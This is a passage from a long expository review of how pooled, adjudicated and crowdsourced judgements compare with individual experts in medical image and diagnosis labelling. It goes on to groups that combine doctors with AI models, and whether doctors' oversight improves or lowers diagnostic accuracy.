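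| Feature | Dermatologists with one another | Users with one another | Users with the dermatologists' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Globules | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Lines | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Network structures | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Signs of regression | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Blood vessels | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The figures in the last column are high partly because a majority answer is less erratic than any one dermatologist's, and so easier to agree with. Kentley and colleagues also selected for agreement with experts by keeping only users who got at least 83% of the images with clear expert labels right. The figures therefore don't show that users understood the features better than dermatologists did. The result suggests that suitable users can learn experts' conventions for these broad groups, but it isn't evidence that they could label the original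 31 features, on which the experts couldn't agree.

An ultrasound study shows that a crowd can do well overall and still miss subtle findings. B-lines are bright streaks on a lung scan that can indicate congestion. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked DiagnosUs users whether short video clips showed no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged ones. The reference standard was the majority verdict of six experts. On 198 test clips, the crowd matched it 87.9% of the time and the average expert 85.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison favours the experts, because each one's vote helped to set the standard. When the researchers judged each expert against the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, and the crowd scored 87.4%.

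The crowd's lead came from the 138 normal clips, those without B-lines. It labelled 137 of them correctly, while experts averaged 91.5%. On the 36 clips with separate B-lines, the crowd was right on 18 and the average expert on 23, a difference that could also be due to chance. Measured against the verdict of all six experts, the crowd's balanced accuracy was 76.1% and the average expert's was 78.2%. But the share of users who voted for separate B-lines distinguished those clips from the others very well, so the crowd would probably have identified more of them with a lower quorum.

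The app counted votes only from users who had recently matched the accepted label on at least 80% of clips. Of 426 users, 114 qualified at some point, and just over half of these had medical experience. Most clips had no expert label at first. Once enough qualified users agreed on such a clip, their answer became the accepted label, and the app used it to train and score everyone else. This saves experts' time, but if the qualified users tend to miss faint B-lines, the app will mark a newcomer who notices them as wrong, and may stop counting that person's votes.

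### When the disease is rare

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This happens mostly because they want more evidence before they say "yes", and their ability to tell a melanoma from a mole can stay the same. For example, in the study by Evans and colleagues described earlier, radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

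Wolfe tested how feedback contributes to the effect. Users judged sets of 80 lesions in which either 20% or 50% were melanomas, with or without being told after each answer whether they were right. With feedback, users became more cautious about saying "melanoma" when it was rare, and missed more. This didn't happen without feedback. One possible reason is that most corrections are for false alarms when melanomas are rare, so users learn to say "melanoma" less often. For example, someone who misjudges a quarter of the melanomas and a quarter of the moles will make 4 misses and 16 false alarms in a set with 16 melanomas, but 10 errors of each kind in a set with 40.

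This reluctance to report melanoma carried over to the next set, even when that set had a different share of melanomas or gave no feedback. It hadn't noticeably faded after two hours, or by the second half of the next set. Practice with many melanomas instead made users more willing to report them. A developer can therefore influence how many cancers a crowd reports by changing the mix of training images. The skin lesion experiment with seven types showed each type equally often in training, which should have discouraged users from ignoring the rare ones.

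Even so, users in that experiment missed more of the rare types among the test images than among the training images. This resembles the low-prevalence effect, but users saw the two kinds of image mixed together, so their expectations couldn't have differed between them. The test images may have been harder, or users may have recognised training images they had seen before.

Experienced doctors also change their threshold. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists 758 old screening mammograms, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed any that either had flagged. Six weeks later, they read the mammograms again with an AI tool.

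| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 2% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% |
| AI tool alone | 69% | 4% |

If 50 of 10,000 women had cancer, the study radiologists, at their rates without AI, would find about ten more cancers than the original screening and recall about 3,100 more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists, who didn't know the share of cancers, gradually realised that it was high and lowered their threshold for recalling women. It may also have mattered that they couldn't see earlier mammograms or information about symptoms, and that nobody's treatment depended on their answers.

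The AI tool's threshold came from ordinary screening, and seeing the tool's output moved the radiologists back towards that threshold. Individual readers withdrew 168 alarms, 57 of them for women who did have cancer, and added only six. After discussion, the teams using AI found 16 cancers that they had missed without it but missed 39 that they had previously found. The AI session always came second, so practice with the same images could explain some of the change.

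Test sets for crowds also differ from a clinic's caseload. In the Vienna contest, 12 of every 30 lesions (40%) were malignant or precancerous, whereas 6% of urgent referrals in England turn out to be cancer. A crowd's sensitivity on such images depends partly on its willingness to flag lesions as suspicious, which might fade if nearly every lesion were harmless.

### Have crowds beaten experts?

The best-known claim is that the app's users beat dermatologists by 78.2% to 74.7%. These figures come from separate studies, and the dermatologists' reported range, 70.8% to 78.6%, includes the crowd's score. Experts' scores also vary between groups by more than the crowd's 3.5-point lead. In the same earlier contest, 27 people with more than ten years' experience averaged 18.8 correct answers out of 30, or 63%. The experts in Vienna scored 68.4%, and those in the skin lesion study that HCPLive reports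 scored 74.2%. Because scores depend on the mix of lesions and on who counts as an expert, the lead is weak evidence that the crowd is more accurate than dermatologists.

The claim also compares many votes with one expert. That comparison is useful to a developer with a fixed budget, who can buy many five-cent votes for the price of a dermatologist's time. It doesn't show that medical students would beat a panel of dermatologists, since pooling answers makes dermatologists more accurate too. Rinner and colleagues couldn't compare the crowd with such a panel because too few experts had seen the same images. In the ultrasound study, the experts' joint verdict was the reference standard, so the crowd could at best match it. Any B-lines that users spotted but most of the experts missed would have counted as mistakes.

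Crowds also learned from known answers, which someone has to supply. The skin lesion experiment drew on 10,015 training images with established diagnoses. Developers in the earlier contest trained AI models on the same collection, and the three best models averaged 25.4 correct answers in 30, compared with 18.8 for the experts. A developer with that many known answers may not need a crowd, which is more useful when few answers are available. The ultrasound study started with 195 training clips, which the experts spent an average of less than an hour each labeling, and used them to help label almost 2,000 more.

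Centaur Labs has a commercial interest in these results, and its staff co-wrote the ultrasound, skin feature and blood cell papers. The Vienna contest had no such connection and showed a similar benefit from pooling ratings, though its raters were mostly doctors.

A developer running this kind of contest on chatbot answers would need answers with known faults, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning, to train raters and decide whose votes to count. Medical students might learn to find those faults quickly. On questions of preference, though, the prizes would go to whoever best guessed what some panel preferred.

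## Experiments on settling disagreement between raters

When raters disagree about an image, a developer can take a vote, ask experts to *adjudicate* (review and discuss the image until they agree on a label), or keep every rater's label. The choice affects the labels used to train a model and the model's test score.

### A vote and a discussion among the same three doctors

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and patients with moderate or worse disease need to see a specialist. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs independently. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all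 three agreed on a grade.

Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. Of the 210 photographs graded moderate or worse after discussion, the majority vote had missed 25 (11.9%), while single specialists had missed 18% to 26%.

The majority had graded 22 of those 25 eyes as healthy. Because the panel discussed only disagreements, presumably two specialists saw no disease in each of these eyes and one saw some. A majority vote would have missed all 22 cases, along with 58 more cases of mild disease. Flagging every photograph in which at least one specialist saw disease would have caught them, but Krause and colleagues don't report how often the panel rejected a single specialist's finding after discussion, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

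The vote didn't push any of the 66 severe or proliferative cases below the referral threshold, but it graded 13 severe cases as moderate. The study therefore shows that votes miss borderline disease, and it provides less evidence about dangerous cases that look harmless. If all three specialists overlooked a diseased eye, they never discussed it, and the study counted it as healthy.

Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussion also graded the photographs. Their majority missed 34 of the 210 cases. A retina specialist then looked for the reason behind each of the 193 differences between their majority grade and the adjudicated one. The most common reason, in 69 photographs, was a missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel), which usually changed the grade by only one step. In 39 photographs, the difference came from an artifact, such as dust on the lens, which the ophthalmologists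 had mostly mistaken for disease. Of the 22 photographs they graded two steps too low, half involved a hemorrhage that they hadn't recognised as one.

### What adjudicated labels did for the model

Krause and colleagues trained their AI model on about 1.7 million photographs with unadjudicated grades. They used a separate set of 3,737 photographs with adjudicated grades, equal to 0.22% of the training set, only to choose settings such as image resolution. The table shows the model's area under the curve (AUC) for moderate or worse disease. The AUC is the chance that the model scores an eye with that level of disease higher than one without it.

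| Reference standard | Earlier model | Earlier model, sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated grade | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The earlier model scored better against the vote than against the adjudicated grades. For mild or worse disease, higher-resolution images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated grades, but by less than one percentage point against the vote. A microaneurysm can take up less than one pixel in the lower-resolution images and about seven in the higher-resolution ones. If two of the three specialists overlook a microaneurysm, a model that finds it loses credit under the vote. A developer who relied on the vote might therefore have kept the lower-resolution images.

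The final model also had more training data, a newer design and ten networks instead of one, so the rise from 0.942 to 0.986 doesn't measure the effect of adjudication alone. Krause and colleagues didn't build an otherwise identical model with settings chosen by vote. At the sensitive threshold they chose, the final model missed 6 of the 210 cases and raised 123 false alarms, whereas the specialists' vote missed 25 and raised 10.

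Adjudicated grades may also reflect the habits of one panel. The specialists found that the official definitions left gaps, for example over how many hemorrhages make a case severe, and they agreed on more precise ones as they worked. Another panel might have chosen different definitions. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, checked for this by giving 1,100 chest X-rays to two panels of three radiologists. Majority votes from the two panels agreed more often than individual radiologists did on all six findings studied. Discussion through a website increased agreement further for only some findings, mainly by reducing the number missed. A developer could reserve discussion for the findings where it makes labels more consistent, although two panels can still agree on a wrong answer.

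Some developers have only two readings per image, so a vote can't break a tie. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) describes several fixed rules for resolving ties. One labels a finding positive if either reader reports it, another requires both readers, and a third marks a tie as "uncertain". Marking it uncertain postpones the decision, which helps only if someone later reviews those cases. The paper also presents a small network trained to predict the adjudicated label from the two readers' answers on all findings at once, so that developers can apply it to collections that nobody has adjudicated.

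### Which disputes discussion resolves

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied the discussions raters hold to settle disagreements. They recruited 36 sleep technologists. Sleep technologists divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second windows and assign each window to one of five stages, such as deep sleep or REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. The technologists worked in twelve panels of three, and each panel scored one patient's night. All three panel members agreed on 56% of the 10,349 windows, which left 4,543 with some disagreement.

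The technologists then took turns reviewing the disputed windows online. Each had to choose a stage, cite at least one rule from the scoring guidelines and state how far the recording met that rule's conditions. Later reviewers could read these reasons. After each member had reviewed the disputes once, the panels had settled 63% of them, leaving 1,667 unresolved.

Disputes among panel members tended to last when they were about whether a particular pattern was present, above all the slow waves that mark deep sleep. Disputes involving major body movements were easier to settle. This finding is partly circular, since a technologist who chooses deep sleep will cite slow waves and one who chooses another stage often won't. But it does suggest that many lasting disputes were about what the recording showed, such as whether a faint wave was there, which citing a rule doesn't settle.

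Technologists also disagreed more at first when they had scaled the signals differently, but these disputes were no harder to resolve. The odds that a dispute would remain unresolved were about 2.3 times as high when only some panel members had switched on a filter that removes certain frequencies. Schaekermann and colleagues suggest letting experts view the data with a colleague's display settings. Panels that mixed more and less experienced members also disagreed more and were less likely to resolve their disputes. This last result is weaker than it would seem from the number of windows, because there were only twelve panels and each saw a different patient.

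The recordings had no independent right answer, so the study measures agreement rather than accuracy. Discussion changed the share of sleep scored as REM by between -7.5% and +1.4%. Doctors use that share to assess several brain and sleep disorders, so discussion could therefore affect a diagnosis.

### Seniority and the lone dissenter

Before building the website, Schaekermann and colleagues watched three technologists discuss cases in person and then by video. The discussions sometimes favoured the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert, so the final system hid names and backgrounds and replaced speech with text. The team didn't test how much anonymity helped, but the precaution makes sense for a panel where a trainee may be the only one to suspect melanoma.

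Anonymous raters can still feel pressure to agree with the majority. The website showed how many votes each stage had. A lone dissenter who reviewed first would see two votes against them but no reasons, because nobody had written any yet. If the dissenter switched, the dispute would end before the others had looked again. Schaekermann and colleagues report how many disputes ended but not how often the minority won. A panel looking for rare serious cases could ask the dissenter to write down what they saw before anyone sees the count, and keep the original readings even after the panel agrees.

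Discussion also doesn't guarantee a stable label for text. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) examines labels for "hallucinations", false statements in AI-written medical text. First-pass annotators often accepted statements that adjudicators judged wrong, so a vote among such annotators could miss many errors. Two styles of adjudication agreed better with each other than either did with the first pass, but their agreement was still poor. A later section covers other causes of doctors' disagreements about chatbot answers.

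### Scoring a model against a spread of opinion

One technologist in the sleep study wanted truly subjective cases to be recorded as such, without a forced consensus. Stutz and colleagues do this for skin lesions by drawing many plausible rankings of the possible conditions for each lesion. They score a model by the share of draws in which its answer includes the top-ranked condition, averaged over all lesions.

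Suppose two models each list up to three conditions for each of 100 lesions. For 80 lesions, the dermatologists' ratings leave no doubt about the diagnosis. For the other 20, hemangioma comes first in 60% of the draws and melanoma in 40%, so a single-answer standard would record hemangioma. Model A lists hemangioma but not melanoma for these 20, while model B lists both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
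| Correct on the 80 clear lesions | 80 | 78 |
| Correct on the 20 disputed lesions, single answer | 20 | 20 |
| Correct on the 20 disputed lesions, average over draws | 12 | 20 |
| **Score with a single answer** | **100%** | **98%** |
| **Score with the spread** | **92%** | **98%** |

The model that never warns of melanoma scores higher than the other model against the single answer, but lower against the spread of answers. In the real data, at least a quarter of the images had substantial uncertainty about the top condition, and a model's accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws. A small lead on such a test may therefore be weak evidence that one model is better.

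The score depends on how much one trusts the dermatologists, which Stutz and colleagues represent with an adjustable number. With complete trust, every draw gives the same ranking, and the score equals the ordinary one. The data don't show which level of trust is right, so the researchers report results for a range of levels.

Collecting more opinions can also hide the minority view again. If, for each disputed lesion, 60 of a hundred dermatologists put hemangioma first and 40 put melanoma first, hemangioma would come first in about 98% of the draws. Model A's score would rise to 99.6%, ahead of model B. The draws measure uncertainty about which condition ranks first, and that uncertainty shrinks as opinions accumulate, even if the photograph remains ambiguous. Stutz and colleagues therefore also compare a model's top two or three conditions with the dermatologists' top two or three. The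 models did far worse on this test, and their ranking changed.

Accepting any expert's answer as correct is simpler but doesn't settle their disagreement. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) scores its model against a voted list of diagnoses and also reports how often the model agreed with at least one of three dermatologists. The second measure gives full credit for "hemangioma" if one dermatologist agrees, even if another suspects melanoma.

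*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when certainty about the correct answers is low, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If dermatologists split evenly between two diagnoses, a new dermatologist will match a colleague's answer half the time, the same rate as choosing between the two by coin flip. A test made up of such cases can't show whether a model is as good as an expert.

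### Turning the spread into a decision

A doctor can't decide what to do with a patient from the spread of raters' opinions alone. In the opening example, six dermatologists gave melanoma 29% of the points they awarded to all conditions. That share measures how strongly they suspect melanoma, not how likely it is. If it were a probability, a doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk is at least 10% would order one here. To learn the probability, someone would have to check biopsy results to see how often lesions with a similar share turn out to be melanoma.

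A model can also list several possible conditions, with enough entries to include the right one at a chosen rate. Developers use images with known labels to set the length of these lists. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that when those labels are chosen by vote, the lists cover too little of the dermatologists' opinion. Lists meant to reach 72% coverage fell short by 10% on average. Drawing the labels from the spread of dermatologists' opinions closed the gap, because a condition that lost the vote, such as melanoma, then counted as the answer in some draws.

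A doctor could then investigate any lesion whose list includes melanoma. But the 72% is an average over all lesions, so where melanoma is rare, the lists could reach 72% even if they missed every melanoma. A developer would need to check coverage of melanoma separately.

The spread in raters' grades can also be useful in training. Schaekermann and colleagues cite work by Guan and others, who trained models to imitate individual graders of retinal photographs. When judged against adjudicated grades, these models combined did better than one model trained on majority labels.

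### Predicting which images will divide doctors

Collecting several opinions on every image is expensive. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to predict from a retinal photograph how much doctors would disagree, so that a clinic could send the hardest cases to a second doctor. In their main collection, the grades for more than 20% of the photographs fell on both sides of the referral threshold. One of their measures of disagreement is the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to a photograph differ:

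disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅²)

where each p is the share of doctors who chose that grade.

Raghu and colleagues prove that training a model to predict the shares and then applying the formula tends to overstate disagreement when doctors have information the model lacks. Suppose a model can't distinguish two patients' photographs, but their medical histories lead every doctor to grade one patient as healthy and the other as severe. The model predicts a 50:50 split for each patient, which the formula turns into a disagreement of 0.5. The doctors agree about both patients, so the true figure is zero. Training a model to predict disagreement directly avoids this error.

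In practice, direct prediction was modestly better at distinguishing photographs with high disagreement from those with low disagreement, with an AUC of 78.1% compared with 76.6% for the best version of the two-step method. Raghu and colleagues also ranked photographs by how far individual doctors' grades were from an adjudicated grade. The direct models' rankings were about as accurate as rankings based on five doctors' grades.

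One of their tests resembles the problem of missed serious cases. Among photographs that most doctors had graded as healthy, the best direct model predicted where adjudicators would disagree with the majority, with an AUC of 84.6%. A clinic could use such a model to choose which "healthy" grades to check again. The study didn't test whether these checks would help patients.

The choice of measure matters when only one doctor sees serious disease. If nine doctors grade an eye 1 (healthy) and one grades it 5 (proliferative), the formula gives 0.18. If five choose 1 and five choose 2 (mild), it gives 0.5, although neither grade would lead to a referral. A clinic that used this measure would send the second eye for another opinion first. Raghu and colleagues also used the variance of the grades, which gives more weight to large differences. The variance is 1.44 for the first eye and 0.25 for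 the second, so a clinic that used variance would send the first eye first.

*CheXthought* (2026) applies the idea to chest X-rays that between 2 and 36 readers had interpreted. On 300 test images, its model predicted an average disagreement of 36.0%, and the observed average was 31.8%. Close averages don't show that the model can pick out the difficult images, since a model that predicted 32% for every X-ray would come even closer.

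Developers can also use predicted disagreement when they score a model. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) uses the size of a disagreement to set how much each error counts. If errors on disputed images counted for less, a model's score would drop only slightly when it missed a melanoma that only one dermatologist in six had recognised. The harm from a missed melanoma doesn't depend on how many dermatologists recognised it, so such a score would need a separate weight for how serious the disease is.

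## Groups that mix doctors and AI models

An AI model that reads a scan or lists possible diagnoses gives the same kind of answer as a doctor, so a pooling rule can count its answer as one more vote. Some breast screening services already use AI as a reader in this way. The same mathematics of sensitivity, false alarms and correlated errors applies to the model, and shows what human oversight can achieve. A doctor corrects the model's error only when the doctor is right and the rule selects the doctor's answer.

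The errors of a clinician and a model are *complementary* to the extent that they fall on different cases. Two models can each be 90% accurate and still differ in how useful they are, because one may fail on the cases that clinicians get wrong while the other gets those cases right. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, therefore propose sorting cases by who got them wrong: neither, only the clinician, only the model, or both.

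### Physicians and five language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested groups combining physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, which also supplied data for the two earlier studies of general diagnosis. Physicians had given 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. About 59% of the physicians were residents, and most of the others were attending physicians. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) and asked each for a ranked list of its five most probable diagnoses.

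To combine free-text answers, software first looked for an exact match in SNOMED CT, the medical dictionary that Kurvers and colleagues had used. It found one for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, it converted the answers and dictionary entries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and chose the closest entry. This kept every answer, whereas Kurvers and colleagues had discarded those without a match. The two methods agreed on 99.4% of the answers that had an exact match, though those are presumably easier to match.

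The team then used the same points rule as the earlier studies, but multiplied each rater's points by a weight. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 and a physician has a weight of 0.6. The model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, and the physician lists only the clot. Pneumonia gets 1 point and the clot gets 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the clot ranks first. The physician can therefore move the model's second choice to the top, but a diagnosis that only the physician listed would get at most 0.6 points and rank below pneumonia.

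The team learned the weights on one-fifth of the cases and tested them on the others. Everyone started with a weight of 1. When scoring only whether an answer was right or wrong, a rater who got a training case right gained

increase in weight = share of the group that got the case wrong

In a group of five, a rater who was right when the other four were wrong gained 0.8, and no rater gained anything when all five were right. The weights therefore reward raters for being right when others are wrong, as well as for being accurate. All physicians shared one weight because many had solved only a few cases.

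Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. Four of the five models beat the average physician, and all five combined beat 85% of physicians, yet every model became more accurate when combined with a single physician. Adding a model also improved nearly every group of physicians, and even the weakest model usually helped a little. A group of physicians gained more from adding either of the two best models than from adding another physician.

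The same pattern held when medical students replaced the physicians. The 1,037 students were less accurate than the physicians on average, but groups that combined students and models outperformed single physicians and even groups of physicians. This is probably due in large part to the models, which did well on their own.

### Why less accurate physicians could help

The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians named it 55% to 65% of the time. Single physicians missed the right diagnosis in 49% of all cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of the cases those physicians missed.

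Even so, physicians and models often failed on the same cases. Individual physicians named the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in at most 38% of the cases that any one model missed. The figures imply that a physician and the model that missed the fewest cases both failed in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent.

Pooling physicians' and models' diagnoses worked anyway, partly because the two tended to make different mistakes. A physician and a model were less likely to rank the same diagnosis first when both were wrong than they were overall. With thousands of possible diagnoses, wrong answers are spread across many options, while right answers add up on one. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lesion is malignant, because two raters who are both wrong must give the same answer.

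Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. A second model is therefore more likely than a doctor to repeat the first model's mistake. Developers who use one model to grade another's medical answers may miss mistakes that both models make.

Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they found an upper limit on what to expect in ordinary practice. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases, and the study left out cases with images. Two of the study's authors co-founded the platform and have a financial interest in it.

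### Skin lesions in 2020 and 2026

Combining people's votes with an AI model's predictions had already improved the diagnosis of skin lesions. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, used the test images that Duhaime's app users later labelled. Single raters chose the correct lesion type from seven options in 64.8% of cases, simulated groups in 73.7% and a neural network in 76.9%. Combining the group's votes with the network's probabilities raised accuracy to 81.0%. The group's and the network's accuracy differed by only about three percentage points, which fits the finding that pooling works best among raters of similar skill.

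The study also tested the network as an adviser. The 302 raters, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnosed images alone and then again after seeing the network's probability for each type. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, but experts gained only when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues also altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong answer, and raters at every level of experience then did worse than they had alone. The altered output couldn't have affected votes cast before raters saw it.

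*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison of AI with 652 physicians mentioned earlier. PanDerm, a large model trained on skin images, chose the right one of nine categories in 72.2% of cases, two percentage points below doctors with more than ten years' experience. An older type of network scored 56.7%. A version of PanDerm that also received clinical photographs and patient details scored lower than the first version, at 66.3%. The researchers suspect that these photographs showed lesions from further away than the images in its training data did.

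When judging only whether a lesion was malignant, PanDerm and the doctors tended to make opposite errors. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) gives PanDerm's balanced accuracy as 82% and its specificity as 94%, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%. According to The ASCO Post, physicians' specificity was 65%, but the experts found the most cancers. At these rates, in 1,000 urgent referrals with 60 cancers, PanDerm would miss about 18 cancers and raise 56 false alarms, while physicians would raise 329 false alarms. PanDerm might miss fewer cancers in practice, since the researchers deliberately included rare and atypical tumours.

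Many of the cancers that PanDerm missed seemed to be on the hands and feet, perhaps because public training collections contain few melanomas from there. A clinic could have a doctor check every lesion on the hands and feet, however confident the model is. Anriot and colleagues didn't pool the doctors' answers with the model's, so it is unknown how much this would help.

### When the model is much better than the doctors

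The language models in the 2025 study date from 2023 and 2024, and today's are far stronger. Even in that study, the best model gained the least from adding physicians. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue in the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care* (2026) that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (2026) reports some of their evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians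 have to stay involved, and asked whether people with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. His argument is about what patients want, so it would hold even if the model were more accurate.

For yes-or-no questions, the mathematics of pooling supports the essay's argument. If two doctors are each right with probability h and all errors are independent, a majority vote of the doctors and a model beats the model only if the model's accuracy is below

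h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

When two doctors who are each right 80% of the time vote with an AI model, and their errors are independent, the majority is more accurate than the model alone only if the model's accuracy is below about 94%. Adding the doctors would raise accuracy from 90% to 92.8% with a 90% model, but lower it from 95% to 94.4% with a 95% model. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right prevents this loss, because the 95% model's weight of 2.94 exceeds the doctors' combined weight of 2.77. But the doctors can then never change the model's answer, so their votes provide no oversight.

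A doctor who knows when to overrule a model can improve on its decisions even when the model is much more accurate. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive the exact condition for this, assuming that the final decision always follows the doctor and the model when they agree. If the model is more accurate than the doctor, the combination is more accurate than either alone if and only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases where the doctor's answer is chosen over the model's. This is because each correct overruling adds one correct decision compared with using the model alone, and each mistaken overruling removes one.

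The researchers checked this against seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns show how often clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, and whether they were right to do so.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Rightly kept own answer | Wrongly kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
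| Knee MR scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bowel videos, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Bowel videos, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Bowel videos, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Bowel videos, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone only in the last three studies, where the clinicians had been slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, clinicians kept their own answer too often when the AI was right. Five of the seven studies simulated the AI's answers, and the X-ray study had only twelve images, so the table provides little evidence about current models.

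These clinicians saw the AI's answer before deciding, which isn't the same as pooling independent votes. Emanuel and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the AI systems were older than today's language models, and results varied greatly. Showing doctors an AI's answer can also have little effect. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses data from 227 radiologists, whose accuracy rose by only 0.52 percentage points with AI. A pooling rule avoids doctors trusting advice too much or too little, but someone still has to decide how much weight each judgment gets.

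### Which errors doctors still catch

Studies of models from 2026 have mostly compared their answers with doctors' answers instead of pooling the two. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), eight physicians in Poland and five AI systems questioned 150 simulated patients. Doctorina, made by the company that ran the study, put the designated diagnosis first in 82.0% of cases. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, did so in 66.7% to 78.7% of cases, and the physicians did so in 57.0%.

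All five AI systems missed the diagnosis in eight cases. One or two physicians had seen each of these patients, and in seven of the eight cases the physicians missed it too. If they had been as accurate on these cases as on the others, and their errors had been independent, they would have missed only about two. Other AI systems were more help in catching Doctorina's errors. At least one of them was right in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina got wrong, though physicians may also have been right in some of those 19.

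This suggests that doctors might rarely correct the errors of a group of strong models, but eight invented cases are too few to establish that. The designated diagnosis may also have been debatable in cases that everyone missed. And because the patients were simulated, the doctors had no chance to examine them and notice something the models couldn't.

Doctors' votes seem most likely to help when they have such extra information or when the model has little relevant training data, as with melanomas on the hands and feet. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that in a few recent studies doctors still matched or outperformed AI, including on cases with atypical features.

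### A second doctor only when doctor and model disagree

A health service may want a person to approve every decision even if that doesn't improve accuracy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a cheap way to do this. A doctor and a model judge the case independently, and if they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second doctor decides. The outcome is the same as for a majority vote of two doctors and a model, but most cases need only one doctor. If each doctor is right with probability h, the model with probability m, and their errors are independent:

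doctors needed per case = 2 − hm − (1 − h)(1 − m)

If doctors are right 80% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time, the tree is right 92.8% of the time and uses an average of 1.26 doctors per case. A vote among three doctors, with the third called only to break a tie, is right 89.6% of the time and uses an average of 2.32 doctors per case.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, two on skin cancer and the others on topics such as spotting faked videos. In all six, it was more accurate than a vote among three people, by as much as 10.4 percentage points on one set of skin images, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, so requiring human approval still lowered accuracy on these tasks.

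In this scheme, the model's threshold affects how many doctors must suspect cancer for the tree to flag a lesion. One is enough if the model flags every lesion, and both are needed if it flags none. At any setting in between, a melanoma that the first doctor calls harmless and the model doesn't flag never reaches a second doctor.

Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for a dangerous disease. When dermatologists check the lesions that DERM would discharge, they can flag more lesions but can't clear any that DERM has flagged. By the earlier rough estimate, this catches a few extra cancers but keeps many more healthy people on the urgent pathway. The check makes the system less accurate overall, but a health service might still want it.

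### Checking whether doctors' votes still help

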